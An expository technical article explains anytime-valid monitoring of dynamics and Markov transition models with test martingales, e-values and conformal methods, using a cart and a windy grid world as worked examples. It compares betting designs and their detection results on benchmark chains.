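# Anytime-valid monitoring of dynamics models with test martingales and conformal methods

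## What a dynamics monitor tests, and why it can be read after every step

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a system, or a probability distribution over it, from the current state and the action taken. Controllers for vehicles, robots and industrial plant use such models to choose their actions, and they choose badly when the predictions are wrong. A model that fitted last month's data may no longer describe the machine once tyres wear, loads shift or the floor gets wet. A dynamics monitor is a statistical procedure that runs alongside the controller, checks each transition (a state, the action taken and the state that followed) as it arrives, and raises an alarm once the transitions have become hard to reconcile with the model. The monitor is *anytime-valid* if its bound on false alarms holds however often someone reads it and whenever they decide to stop.

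Twenty times a second, a model predicts the next position of a cart on a straight track. It assumes that the prediction error is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 mm, regardless of what happened before. If the model is correct, dividing each observed error by 2 mm gives a standardised error x that is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution N(0, 1). One error of 3 mm, or even two in a row, would be little reason to doubt the model. But if the track begins to tilt and the errors now average +1 mm, or half a standard deviation, positive errors will keep outnumbering negative ones. The engineer would like to check after every step whether the errors so far are reason enough to stop trusting the model.

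### Why a fixed-sample test fails when someone repeats it

The textbook test fixes a number of steps n in advance, adds up the n standardised errors to get a sum S, and rejects the model if S/√n lies outside ±1.96. The test rejects a correct model 5% of the time if it is run only once, at the chosen n. An engineer who computes S/√n after every step and stops at the first value outside the band has another chance of a false alarm twenty times a second, so the overall false alarm rate is higher than 5%.

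Medical statisticians have studied this problem because doctors also look at a trial's results before it ends. In 1978 *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulated the chance that at least one of a series of 5% tests comes out significant when two treatments are equally good. The chance is 14% with 5 looks, 25% with 20, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. With no limit on the number of looks, it is 100%. The table assumes normal data with known variance and equally spaced looks. The cart meets these assumptions, so the same figures apply. It reaches 1,000 looks in 50 seconds, so more than half of all healthy carts would raise an alarm within the first minute.

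Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 interim looks and got results consistent with the old table. The naive rule gave false positives in 37.6% of runs, while an e-value procedure of the kind described later gave them in 2.2%, below its theoretical ceiling of 5%.

An alarm is eventually certain because S is a random walk. By the law of the iterated logarithm, S/√n keeps making excursions of size about √(2 log log n), which grows very slowly but without limit, so S/√n eventually passes 1.96 or any other constant. Waiting for more data before rejecting does not help much. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about experiments on websites, tested a user who rejects only when the p-value is below 5% and a sample-size calculator reports that enough data have come in. After 10,000 observations, that user's error rate was still more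 than double the nominal rate.

Group-sequential designs solve the problem for trials that schedule their looks in advance. A controller has no such schedule, and often nobody can reconstruct one afterwards. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coin that came up heads seven times in eight tosses, including the last five. If the experimenter had planned to toss the coin eight times, the p-value against a fair coin is 0.035. If she had planned to stop after five heads in a row, the p-value for the same tosses is 0.078. An engineer who inherits a log from a run that someone stopped because "the cart looked odd" does not know which p-value calculation applies.

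### Bets against the model

An *e-value* is a nonnegative number computed from data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the claim that a monitor tries to refute, here that the cart's model is right. Ramdas and Wang explain the definition with a contract that costs a sceptic one dollar and pays her the e-value in dollars once the outcome is known. Anyone who believes the null hypothesis can sell this contract without expecting a loss. If the sceptic receives twenty dollars, either she was very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

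For the cart, a suitable contract on one error x pays

exp(μx − μ²/2),

where the sceptic picks the number μ before seeing x. If x comes from N(0, 1), the average of exp(μx) is exp(μ²/2), so the expected payoff is exactly 1 for every μ. The payoff is also a likelihood ratio: the density of x under N(μ, 1) divided by its density under N(0, 1). Choosing μ = 0.5 amounts to betting that the errors now average half a standard deviation.

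The sceptic starts with 1 and stakes everything at each step. Her *wealth* W is the running product of the payoffs. If the model is right, her expected wealth after the next step equals her current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a *test martingale*. If some bets are unfavourable to her, so that her expected wealth may also fall, the process is a *test supermartingale*. She may change μ at every step, as long as she chooses it using only past data.

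Here are five steps of the cart with μ = 0.5:

| Step | Error (mm) | Standardised error x | Payoff exp(0.5x − 0.125) | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | 0.9 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| 3 | +2.8 | 1.4 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| 4 | +1.2 | 0.6 | 1.19 | 2.23 |
| 5 | +2.2 | 1.1 | 1.53 | 3.40 |

Four of the five errors were positive, and the sceptic has more than tripled her money. That is mild evidence, but an alarm at the 5% level requires a wealth of 20.

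Taking logarithms shows that the rule "alarm at 20" triggers when the sum of the standardised errors reaches about 6 + 0.25t, where t is the number of steps so far. The naive test, on its positive side, uses the boundary 1.96√t. After 1,000 steps, the naive boundary is 62 and the betting boundary is 256, while the sum of 1,000 healthy errors has a standard deviation of about 32. A random walk without drift always crosses a square-root boundary eventually, but it usually never crosses a straight line that rises with t.

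This bet makes money only on positive errors. A sceptic who does not know which way the track might tilt can split her dollar between μ = 0.5 and μ = −0.5 and add up the two fortunes. An average of test martingales is a test martingale, so the guarantee still holds. She ends up with at least half of what she would have had by putting the whole dollar on the better of the two bets.

### Ville's inequality

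*Ville's inequality* states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the wealth is checked after every step.

To prove this, suppose the sceptic bets until her wealth first reaches 1/α, or until step n if that comes first, and then keeps her money. Stopping is equivalent to making bets that return exactly her stake whatever happens, so her bets are still fair and her expected final wealth is at most 1. She finishes with at least 1/α in runs that reach the threshold and at least zero in the others, because wealth cannot go negative. Her expected final wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × P(threshold reached by step n). Since it is also at most 1, that probability is at most α. This bound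 holds for every n, so the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is also at most α.

The bound is usually a little loose, because wealth moves in jumps and tends to overshoot the threshold. The argument requires only that each bet be fair given the past, so the errors don't have to be Gaussian or independent.

Some null hypotheses contain many distributions, and then a single fair game against all of them at once may be too feeble to be useful. An *e-process* covers these cases. It is a running statistic whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang describe an equivalent picture in which the sceptic plays a separate game against each distribution and reports the smallest of her fortunes. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales, and Ville's inequality holds for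 all of them. (Usage varies: Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, reserve the word for supermartingales.)

In the definition, "whenever one stops" means stopping by a rule that uses only the information on which the process is defined. An operator who also watches a camera and stops when she sees a wheel about to slip may be using more information, and the expected wealth at her stopping time can then exceed 1. The bound on alarms still holds, because it concerns whether the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which doesn't depend on why she stops.

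Most of these ideas are old. Jean Ville brought martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences; he was not interested in testing. In 1945, Abraham Wald's sequential analysis used the running likelihood ratio to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. Herbert Robbins later studied tests that may run forever if the null hypothesis is true. Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk, Peter Grünwald and others developed the modern theory of testing by betting. According to Ramdas and Wang, five researchers settled on the name "e-value" in a video call in 2020.

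### How fast the wealth grows

Ville's inequality is silent about power. A sceptic who never bets keeps a wealth of 1 forever and satisfies the inequality perfectly. The useful measure is the *growth rate* g, the average gain in log-wealth per step when the null hypothesis is false. If log-wealth climbs by about g per step and has to reach log(1/α), the wait is roughly

log(1/α) / g

steps, with natural logarithms. Polson and colleagues prove a version of this for likelihood-ratio bets: under conditions on the tails of the log-payoffs, the expected time to reach a threshold b is (log b)/g plus an error of order √(log b).

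If the cart's standardised errors really average δ and the sceptic bets on μ, the growth rate is μδ − μ²/2. It is largest at μ = δ, where it equals δ²/2. With a threshold of 20:

| True average error δ | Growth rate with μ = δ | Steps to alarm | Growth rate with μ = 0.5 | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.375 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 24 | 0.125 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 96 | 0 | no finite estimate |
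| 0.1 | 0.005 | 599 | −0.075 | no finite estimate |

Halving the size of the fault quadruples the wait for an alarm, even for a sceptic who knows that size exactly. A sceptic who bets too boldly for the size of the fault can lose money even when the model is wrong. At δ = 0.1, for example, a sceptic with μ = 0.5 typically goes broke. A stricter alarm level has a smaller effect on the wait. At δ = 0.5, moving from α = 0.05 to α = 0.001 lengthens it from 24 steps to about 55.

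The formula agrees reasonably well with simulation. Ramdas and Wang test a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error held to 5%. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test, which stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or drops to 0.05, needs 139 on average if the coin is biased. Each toss of the biased coin adds about 0.020 to the log-wealth on average, so the formula predicts 149 tosses, which is slightly too many because a few runs end early at the lower threshold. A dynamics monitor has no lower threshold because it should keep running while the cart is healthy.

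Nobody knows δ in advance, so in practice the sceptic learns it from the errors. She can set μ at each step to the average of the errors so far, or split her dollar across a grid of values, so that the most successful bets come to make up most of her wealth. In Ramdas and Wang's illustration, with Gaussian data of true mean 0.3, wealth under both methods eventually grew at the same rate as under a bet set to the true mean, while wealth under a bet fixed at 0.1 grew more slowly. Learning δ badly only delays detection, and the false-alarm bound still holds as long as each μ depends only on the past.

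Classical statistics maximises the probability of rejecting rather than expected log-wealth. For a single test at the 5% level, the bet that does this multiplies wealth by 20 if the data fall in the rejection region and reduces it to zero otherwise. Repeating that bet at every step would be ruinous, because wealth cannot recover from zero. John Kelly proposed expected log-wealth as the target for repeated gambles in 1956. In 1961 Leo Breiman showed that maximising it also minimises the expected time to reach a threshold, in the limit of high thresholds, which is close to a monitor's aim of detecting a faulty model quickly.

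### Two null hypotheses

The bets on the cart test the claim that, given the past, each next state follows a distribution the model allows. The cart's model allows only one, a Gaussian around the predicted position. Other models allow a set of next-state distributions after a given history, called the *uncertainty set*, for instance because friction is known only to within some range. A bet against such a model must have an expected payoff of at most 1 under every distribution in the set.

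This null hypothesis allows dependence between steps. The cart's position depends on its position a moment ago, and the controller uses both, but each bet takes the current state and action as given. The null hypothesis does require the stated law to be correct, including the noise. Suppose the average error is still zero but the true standard deviation is 2.4 mm instead of 2 mm. The model is then false as stated, though perhaps not in a way that would affect any controller. The bound on the probability of an alarm at wealth 20 rises from 5% to 20 to the power −1/1.44, about 12.5%. Users of this kind of monitor have to be able to defend the noise model or else widen the uncertainty set to cover their doubts about it, which makes wealth grow more slowly.

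The other null hypothesis does not require a stated law. Each transition gets a *nonconformity score* that measures how unusual it is, such as the absolute prediction error. The hypothesis is that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the newest of t exchangeable scores is equally likely to hold any rank among them. A sceptic can bet against this using scaled ranks, known as conformal p-values.

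Neither hypothesis implies the other. If the cart's errors average +1 mm from the first second of monitoring, always with the same spread, the model is wrong and the bets in the table above will detect it. The scores are still exchangeable, because the distribution of the errors never changes. Now suppose the model is exactly right, including its prediction that the noise is larger at high speed, and the cart drives slowly for a minute and then fast. The absolute errors grow in the second minute, so exchangeability fails although nothing has gone wrong with the model or the cart.

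The monitor bets on scores rather than on the states themselves because the states of a dynamic system are almost never exchangeable. A cart that rolls forward passes 1 m, 2 m and 3 m in that order, and the reordered sequence 3 m, 1 m, 2 m is physically impossible. States can fail to be exchangeable even when they all have the same distribution. For example, if a state keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives a little fresh noise, its distribution settles down in the long run, but neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.9 and states ten steps apart have one of 0.35. Exchangeability would require every pair to have the same correlation, since reordering can separate neighbours. Given enough time and a good betting strategy, a monitor that tests the raw states for exchangeability will therefore detect that their order carries information.

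Prediction errors are more promising. If the cart's model is right, its standardised errors are independent draws from N(0, 1), even when the positions are strongly dependent, because the prediction already uses all the relevant information from the past. But real models are only roughly right. If the model leaves out a drag that grows with speed, each error depends partly on the current speed. Speed persists from one step to the next, so successive errors are correlated. The scores then partly reflect the order of the states, even though the cart hasn't changed.

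### Two ways to count false alarms

The *probability of false alarm* is the chance that a monitor ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Ville's inequality bounds it by α. The *average run length* is the expected number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. Engineers who monitor production lines have long preferred the average run length, which indicates how often someone will have to check a healthy machine.

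No procedure can have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite average run length. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, then at least 95% of healthy runs never have an alarm. The waiting time in those runs is infinite, so the average is infinite too. A procedure with a finite average run length will therefore eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1.

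The choice depends on what an alarm triggers. If it grounds a vehicle or causes an expensive model to be thrown away, it is worth limiting the probability of any false alarm to 5% over the whole deployment. If it takes up ten minutes of a technician's time, one false alarm a day may be acceptable. For the cart, which runs at twenty steps a second around the clock, that means an average run length of about 1.7 million steps. Detection under the lifetime bound can also take longer than log(1/α)/g, because that formula assumes a wealth of 1 when the fault begins. A sceptic who has bet for hours against a correct model has lost nearly everything and must first win it back, which is why detectors that control the average run length keep starting new bets.

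## A windy grid world tested against a transition model with uncertainty bounds

Many planning and verification tools model a system with a finite set of states and a table of transition probabilities. Each row gives the probability of every possible next state after a particular action in a particular state. The table defines a *Markov decision process* if a controller chooses among several actions, or a *Markov chain* if there is no choice. Software can use the table to compute, for example, the probability that a robot reaches its charging station without hitting a wall, but errors in the table can make the result wrong even when the calculation is correct.

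Fields, Javidi and Shekhar (2025), in *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains*, bet against a table P that someone has specified exactly. Before each step, the sceptic writes down her own probabilities Q̂ for the next state, based on the transitions so far. When the next state x arrives, she multiplies her wealth by Q̂(x)/P(x). If P is right, the expected factor is

Σ P(x) · Q̂(x)/P(x) = Σ Q̂(x) = 1.

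The bet is therefore fair for any probabilities she wrote down that add up to 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

Now suppose that the system really follows another table, Q. Once the sceptic's estimates are close to Q, her log-wealth grows on average by

D(Q‖P) = Σ ρ(i) Σ Q(j|i) log[Q(j|i)/P(j|i)]

per step, where ρ(i) is the share of its time that the system spends in state i. The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two rows for state i, a measure of difference that is zero only if the rows are identical. Fields and colleagues prove that the expected time to an alarm is of order log(1/(αD))/D if the system keeps returning to all its states and the sceptic's estimator learns fast enough. In their simulations with five states, the alarm came sooner the more rows of the table they had altered. A test with a fixed sample size needed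 well over 10,000 observations to be sure of the hardest case, and anyone who didn't know the difficulty in advance would have had to collect that many for the easy cases too.

### Why the test always rejects a learned model

D is positive if any row that the system keeps visiting is even slightly wrong, and a table estimated from data always has some error. Suppose an engineer estimates the probability that a robot's move succeeds from 1,000 recorded moves. If the true value is 0.75, her estimate has a standard error of about 0.014, so she may well put 0.764 in the table. For errors this small, the divergence is about the squared error divided by 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is 0.0005 per step here. A sceptic who knows the true value reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 6,000 further moves.

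The same arithmetic works for any sample size. If the engineer records n moves and her estimate is off by one standard error, D is about 1/(2n) and the alarm comes after about 6n moves. Ten times as much data delays the alarm tenfold but doesn't prevent it. A sceptic who has to learn the true table needs longer, because her early estimates are poor. With m states, this reduces her log-wealth after t steps by at most about ½m(m−1) log t. The evidence grows in proportion to t, so it eventually exceeds this loss.

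The alarm would be correct, since the table is false, but useless, because the engineer knew when she fitted it that its last decimals were wrong. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, conclude that monitoring a single learned model is uninformative. They test a set of models instead and raise an alarm only if the true system lies outside the set.

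### Fair bets against a set of probabilities

The null hypothesis is that each next state follows some distribution in the uncertainty set for the history so far. This distribution may change from step to step and may depend on everything that happened before. The most common kind of uncertainty set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound.

Learning procedures often supply such bounds as confidence intervals, but the engineer has to check that the intervals hold jointly. If a table has 1,000 entries, each with its own 95% interval, about 50 intervals will miss the true value, so the null hypothesis is false before monitoring starts.

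A bet with payoff e(x) is fair for an uncertainty set if

Σ p(x) e(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p in the set.

The expected payoff is linear in p, so if the set is a *polytope* (a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners), it is enough to check the corners. Sets built from lower and upper bounds are always polytopes.

The running example is a line of numbered cells. At each step, an agent chooses left or right. According to the model, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. A move off the end of the line leaves the agent where it is. With uncertainty bounds, the model allows any success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. The real environment has a wind, missing from the model, that adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right. Moves to the right therefore succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability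 0.55, both outside the interval.

Let the agent always choose right. The sceptic bets at payoffs of 1.1 if it ends up one cell to the right and 0.4 if it slips. Among the distributions that the model allows, the one with success probability 0.85 is the best for her, and its expected payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The bet is fair. In the wind, its growth rate is

0.95 log 1.1 + 0.05 log 0.4 ≈ 0.045,

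so her wealth reaches 20 after about log(20)/0.045, or 67 steps. A greedier bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff in the wind is higher, 1.12 against 1.065. But it ruins her at the first slip, which comes after 20 steps on average.

The interval protects the engineer from pointless alarms but slows detection. A sceptic who knows about the wind needs 21 steps to detect it when betting against the exact value of 0.75, and 59 steps with the best possible bet against the interval. If the wind shifted a probability of only 0.1, moves to the right would succeed with probability 0.85 and moves to the left with probability 0.65. Both values lie inside the interval, so no fair bet could make money in the long run, because the average log-payoff is never more than the logarithm of the average payoff, which is at most log 1 = 0. A wind of 0.11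 is just strong enough to detect in principle, but an agent that always moves right would need about 7,500 steps, even if the sceptic knew exactly what to bet on. By choosing the width of the intervals, the engineer therefore also chooses which changes will go undetected.

### From an opinion to a fair bet

A sceptic who doesn't know about the wind can only form an opinion about which outcomes the model assigns too little probability to. She needs a method for turning any such opinion into a fair bet, and Kurečka and colleagues analyse two.

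The *scale construction* starts with positive weights that set the relative sizes of the payoffs, then divides each weight by the largest expected weight under any distribution in the set. With weights of 11 for a success and 4 for a slip, the largest expected weight is 0.85 × 11 + 0.15 × 4 = 9.95, so the payoffs are 1.106 and 0.402. These are slightly better than the 1.1 and 0.4 above, whose largest expected payoff was 0.995, just below the limit of 1.

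The *reverse information projection* uses the weights as a probability distribution q, which represents the sceptic's belief about the next state. It finds the distribution p\* in the uncertainty set that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q, and the bet pays q(x)/p\*(x) when the next state is x. If the sceptic believes that moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95, the nearest allowed value is 0.85, so her bet pays 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.118 for a success and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.333 for a slip. This is the bet that needs 59 steps, and if her belief is true, no fair bet makes her wealth grow faster.

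The projection bet is fair because p\* is the nearest point in the set. Moving a tiny distance from p\* towards any other distribution p in the set cannot reduce the divergence, since nothing in the set is nearer. The divergence's rate of change at the start of this move is 1 − Σ p(x)q(x)/p\*(x), which must therefore be at least zero. So Σ p(x)q(x)/p\*(x) ≤ 1, which is the condition for a fair bet.

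The recipes differ most when the sceptic has nothing to win. Suppose she correctly believes that moves to the right succeed with probability 0.80, well inside the interval. Her belief is then its own projection, so both payoffs are 1 and she keeps her money. With the scale construction, she might weight each outcome by the ratio of her belief to the model's central prediction, 0.80/0.75 for a success and 0.20/0.25 for a slip. The payoffs are then 1.04 and 0.78. She loses about 2% of her wealth per step on average and typically has a seventh of it left after 100 steps. The scale construction avoids such losses only if all her weights are equal.

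For polytopes, Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for every fair bet, some projection bet returns at least as much on every outcome. With interval bounds, both methods take little computation, since the main work is sorting the possible next states.

### Whether anything beats betting

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if a model's uncertainty sets are polytopes, a monitor gains nothing by combining the observations in a way that doesn't amount to a sequence of fair bets, as an e-process can. For any monitor that raises a false alarm with probability at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same bound that raises its alarm no later on every run possible under the model.

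The proof relies on the model constraining each step separately. So if an environment follows one allowed environment for a while and then switches to another, the model allows it too. A set of environments that is closed under such switches, and under random mixtures of them, is called *fork-convex*. For such a set, a known theorem on sequential tests guarantees that every e-process lies below some test supermartingale. The hypothesis that the success probability is constant but unknown is not fork-convex, because switching from one value to another partway through violates it. An engineer who knows that friction never changes cannot express this in separate sets for each step, so her test loses some power.

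The theorem guarantees only that good bets exist. Finding them without knowing the true dynamics is harder, and existing monitors differ a good deal in how they do it.

### Estimating every transition

Kurečka and colleagues compare designs on a line of 13 cells, with an alarm level of α = 0.05 and an agent that chooses left 90% of the time. A sceptic who knows the wind raises the alarm after about 130 steps on average. The growth-rate formula predicts a similar 124 steps, since her best bets gain 0.021 per left move and 0.051 per right move.

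A *transition-wise* monitor estimates each row of the table separately from its own counts. The test by Fields and colleagues handles only exact tables, so the version in the comparison adapts it by projecting the estimated row onto the uncertainty set. With enough data, its bets approach the best possible ones for any kind of fault. But it has to estimate 26 separate success probabilities, one for each of the two actions in each of the 13 cells, although the wind is the same everywhere. It raises the alarm after about 2,100 steps, when the agent has made about 145 left moves and 16 right moves in each cell. In a large state space, most rows never get that many visits.

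Sethi, Kavali and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, prove that a transition-wise test can be optimal in a precise sense. Their null hypothesis is a set of tables, one of which governs the whole run. They show that any test with false-alarm probability α and certain detection needs an expected time of at least

log(1/α)/D\* − C,

where D\* is the smallest divergence D(Q‖P) from the true table Q to any table P in the set, and C depends on Q but not on α. Their own test computes the divergence between the observed transition frequencies and the best-fitting table in the set, weighted by the number of visits to each state. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. As α shrinks towards zero, the expected time divided by log(1/α) approaches 1/D\*, so no other test can be faster to first order.

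The threshold, however, is log(1/α) plus a term that accounts for learning the table. With five states, each visited 200 times, the learning term is about 99, while log(1/α) at α = 0.05 is only 3. The two terms would be equal only at an α of about 10⁻⁴³, so the optimality result has little relevance to a monitor at the 5% level. In one experiment, Sethi and colleagues tested a five-state Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, an algorithm that draws random samples by running a Markov chain. A correct sampler never set off the alarm in their trials, and they estimated the probability of a false alarm at about 10⁻³⁰, far below the 5% they had allowed. Kurečka and colleagues found the test too slow in practice. It detected the wind in none of their grid-world runs, so they use the adapted test by Fields and colleagues as the transition-wise competitor.

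### Pooling everything into one score

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all models are wrong, and measures how well a model predicts instead of testing whether it is true. After each step, a scoring rule compares the predicted distribution with the state that followed. The *Brier score*, for example, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. Lower scores are better. In the line world, the model gives a successful move a probability of 0.75 and a slip 0.25, so a successful move scores 0.125 and a slip scores 1.125.

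The monitor reports the average score so far, with an interval around it. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the average *expected* score at every step of an unlimited run. The scores have to be bounded, but the system needn't be Markov or stationary. Each update takes the same time however long the run, about a quarter of a millisecond even with a million possible next states.

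A score by itself is hard to interpret because it mixes the model's errors with the randomness of the world. If the model of the line world is correct, its average Brier score is 0.375. When the wind raises the success rate of moves to the right to 0.95, the model becomes wrong, but its score on those moves improves to 0.175 because they are more predictable. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a differential monitor, which tracks the difference in score between the model and a reference model on the same transitions.

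The tests of the monitor used eight Markov chains from PRISM, a standard collection of verification benchmarks, with the true transition probabilities as the reference. When the model's probabilities were inverted, so that rare transitions became common, the monitor identified the reference as better after 29 to 52 steps on average. When the model had mild random noise, the monitor did so after 71 to 105 steps in five of the chains, but was still inconclusive after 1,000 steps in the other three. Another variant lets the user give more weight to the transitions that matter for a particular task, such as an exit from a region that is safe and inescapable according to the model.

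Kurečka and colleagues turn such scores into bets. The payoff can then depend on the probability that the model gave to the outcome, but not on which outcome it was. In the line world, the sceptic can therefore bet on "success" or "slip", but not on "right". This still works with 90% left moves, because slips occur at a rate of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 41% and the model allows at most 35%. A sceptic who bets optimally on slips needs about 380 steps. The actual Brier bets take about 650 steps with the best fixed parameter and 1,200 if the sceptic has to find it.

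If the agent now chooses left and right equally often, slips occur at a rate of 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 25%, as the model predicts. Every transition probability in the line is still wrong by 0.2, but a bet on slips alone has no expected gain. The average score doesn't reveal the error either. The model scores 0.175 on right moves and 0.575 on left moves, which average to 0.375, the same as for a correct model. The differential monitor could still detect the problem with a reference model that includes the wind, since that model would average 0.295, but an engineer would have such a model only if they already suspected the wind.

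### Betting on features

The design that Kurečka and colleagues propose lies between these extremes. The user picks a few *features* of each possible next state, and the sceptic weights the outcomes by

w(x) = exp(θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x)),

where φ₁(x) to φ_d(x) are the features and θ₁ to θ_d are parameters that all cells and actions share. A projection or a scaling then turns the weights into a fair bet. For the line world, the features are the logarithm of the predicted probability and the coordinate of the next cell. A positive coefficient on the coordinate means "more likely to end up on the right than the model claims", and evidence for it accumulates in every cell at once. If the coordinate is simply the cell number, θ₁ ≈ 1.43 and θ₂ ≈ 0.69 reproduce the windy probabilities for both actions in every cell except the two at the ends. The sceptic has to learn two numbers instead of 26.

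To learn them, she uses the *method of mixtures*, splitting her dollar as she did when she didn't know which way the cart's track might tilt. She spreads it over all values of θ according to a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and bets each share using its own θ. Her wealth is the total of the shares.

Her loss from not knowing the best θ in advance has a firm bound. For every θ, every number of steps T and every possible run,

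log W(mixture) ≥ log W(θ) − |θ|²/(2σ²) − d log(1 + 2BTσ) − d/2,

where B is the largest absolute value of any feature. The loss grows only with the logarithm of T because changing θ slightly changes the log-payoff of each step slightly. All parameters within a distance of about 1/T of the best one therefore end up with nearly the same wealth after T steps. In d dimensions, that neighbourhood received a share of the original dollar of order 1/T^d, and the logarithm of this share is −d log T. If the best θ gains a steady amount per step, the delay becomes negligible compared with the total waiting time as α goes to zero. The bound holds for the scale construction with any polytope and for the projection with interval bounds.

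A computer can't hold infinitely many shares, so the sceptic splits her dollar equally among 300 bettors, each with a randomly drawn value of θ. This still controls false alarms, and her log-wealth never falls more than log 300 ≈ 5.7 below that of the best bettor. But the logarithmic bound applies to the full mixture, and the best of the 300 values may be some distance from the best θ.

In the 13-cell example, the coordinate bets raise the alarm after about 175 steps if the sceptic uses the best fixed parameter, and after about 350 if she has to learn it. Learning the parameter adds about as many steps as she would need to multiply her capital by a further factor of 20.

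| Design | What the payoff may depend on | Steps to alarm, best fixed parameter | Steps to alarm, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic who knows the wind | everything | 130 | – |
| Coordinate features | predicted probability, position of the next cell | 175 | 350 |
| Brier score | predicted probability only | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | cell, action and next cell, each learned separately | – | 2,100 |

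The example suits the coordinate features because the wind blows equally hard in every cell. If it blew to the right in one half of the line and to the left in the other, the gains and losses of a single coordinate coefficient would largely cancel, much as the slips did for the score-based bets. A transition-wise monitor would still need about 2,100 steps. Adding the squared coordinate as a feature would fix the feature-based design, but the user would have to think of it beforehand.

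### Results on 925 test cases

Kurečka and colleagues compared the designs in 23 environments. Eighteen are Markov chains from PRISM, with between 4 and nearly 19 million states. They simulated each original chain and monitored it against its original transition table or one of nine distorted copies. Some distortions swapped the largest and smallest probabilities in a row, and others added noise. They used each table as an exact model and with four kinds of interval around it, which gives 900 cases. The other five environments are windy grid worlds, each monitored against a model that omits the wind. That model also had five versions, which adds 25 cases. For every case, they ran 300 trajectories of 10,000 steps at α = 0.05.

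No monitor's false alarm rate exceeded 5% in any of the 90 cases with an undistorted table, or in any of the further 58 where the intervals were wide enough to contain the truth.

The detection results cover 210,221 runs from the 835 cases with a distorted table or a missing wind. These are the runs in which a sceptic who knew the true dynamics raised an alarm. In 777 of the cases, the true dynamics lay outside the uncertainty set, and the informed sceptic raised an alarm in about nine out of ten runs. In the remaining tenth, 10,000 steps were too few even for this sceptic to detect the fault, so the shares below describe only faults that could have been found.

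| Monitor (all with the projection) | Undetected runs |
|---|---|
| Feature-based mixture | 5.0% |
| Score-based (spherical score) | 15.8% |
| Transition-wise | 21.5% |

The mixture's features in this comparison were the predicted probability p, its square and its logarithm, with no coordinates. It therefore used the same information as the score-based bets, so its lead over them must come from a more flexible family of bets. The differences in speed were smaller. The mixture raised its alarm earlier than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of runs and later in 11.6%. Against the transition-wise monitor, it was earlier in 20.4% and later in 12.0%, and most of the remaining runs were ties. Transition-wise bets were competitive in chains that were small, revisited the same states often, or had true probabilities close to uniform, which is the monitor's starting assumption before it has any data.

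The choice of construction had less effect than the theory might suggest. For score-based bets, the projection was faster than scaling in 77.2% of runs and slower in 5.0%, although scaling led to detection in more runs overall. For the mixture, the two constructions hardly differed. Its weights can become nearly equal when no bet is favorable, which is when scaling otherwise loses wealth unnecessarily.

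Features made the largest difference in the grid worlds. These include lines of 100 and 1,250 cells and two-dimensional grids, some with obstacles. The agent always picks its direction at random. The informed sceptic raised an alarm in 7,220 of the 7,500 runs. The mixture with coordinate features raised an alarm in nearly twice as many runs as the mixture without them, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. For each of these three monitors, it missed at most four of the runs in which that monitor raised an alarm. In more than 70% of the runs where both it and the transition-wise monitor raised an alarm, it was at least ten times faster.

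The score-based monitor missed 66% of the grid-world runs, and 93% with the Brier score in place of the spherical score. On the lines, left and right are equally frequent, so the errors cancel and these bets have no power. In two dimensions the errors don't quite cancel, because the wind hinders three of the four directions and helps only one. Averaged over all directions, the intended move succeeds 65% of the time instead of 75%. This drop is large enough to detect against a narrow interval, but 65% lies exactly on the boundary of the widest one.

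### Limits

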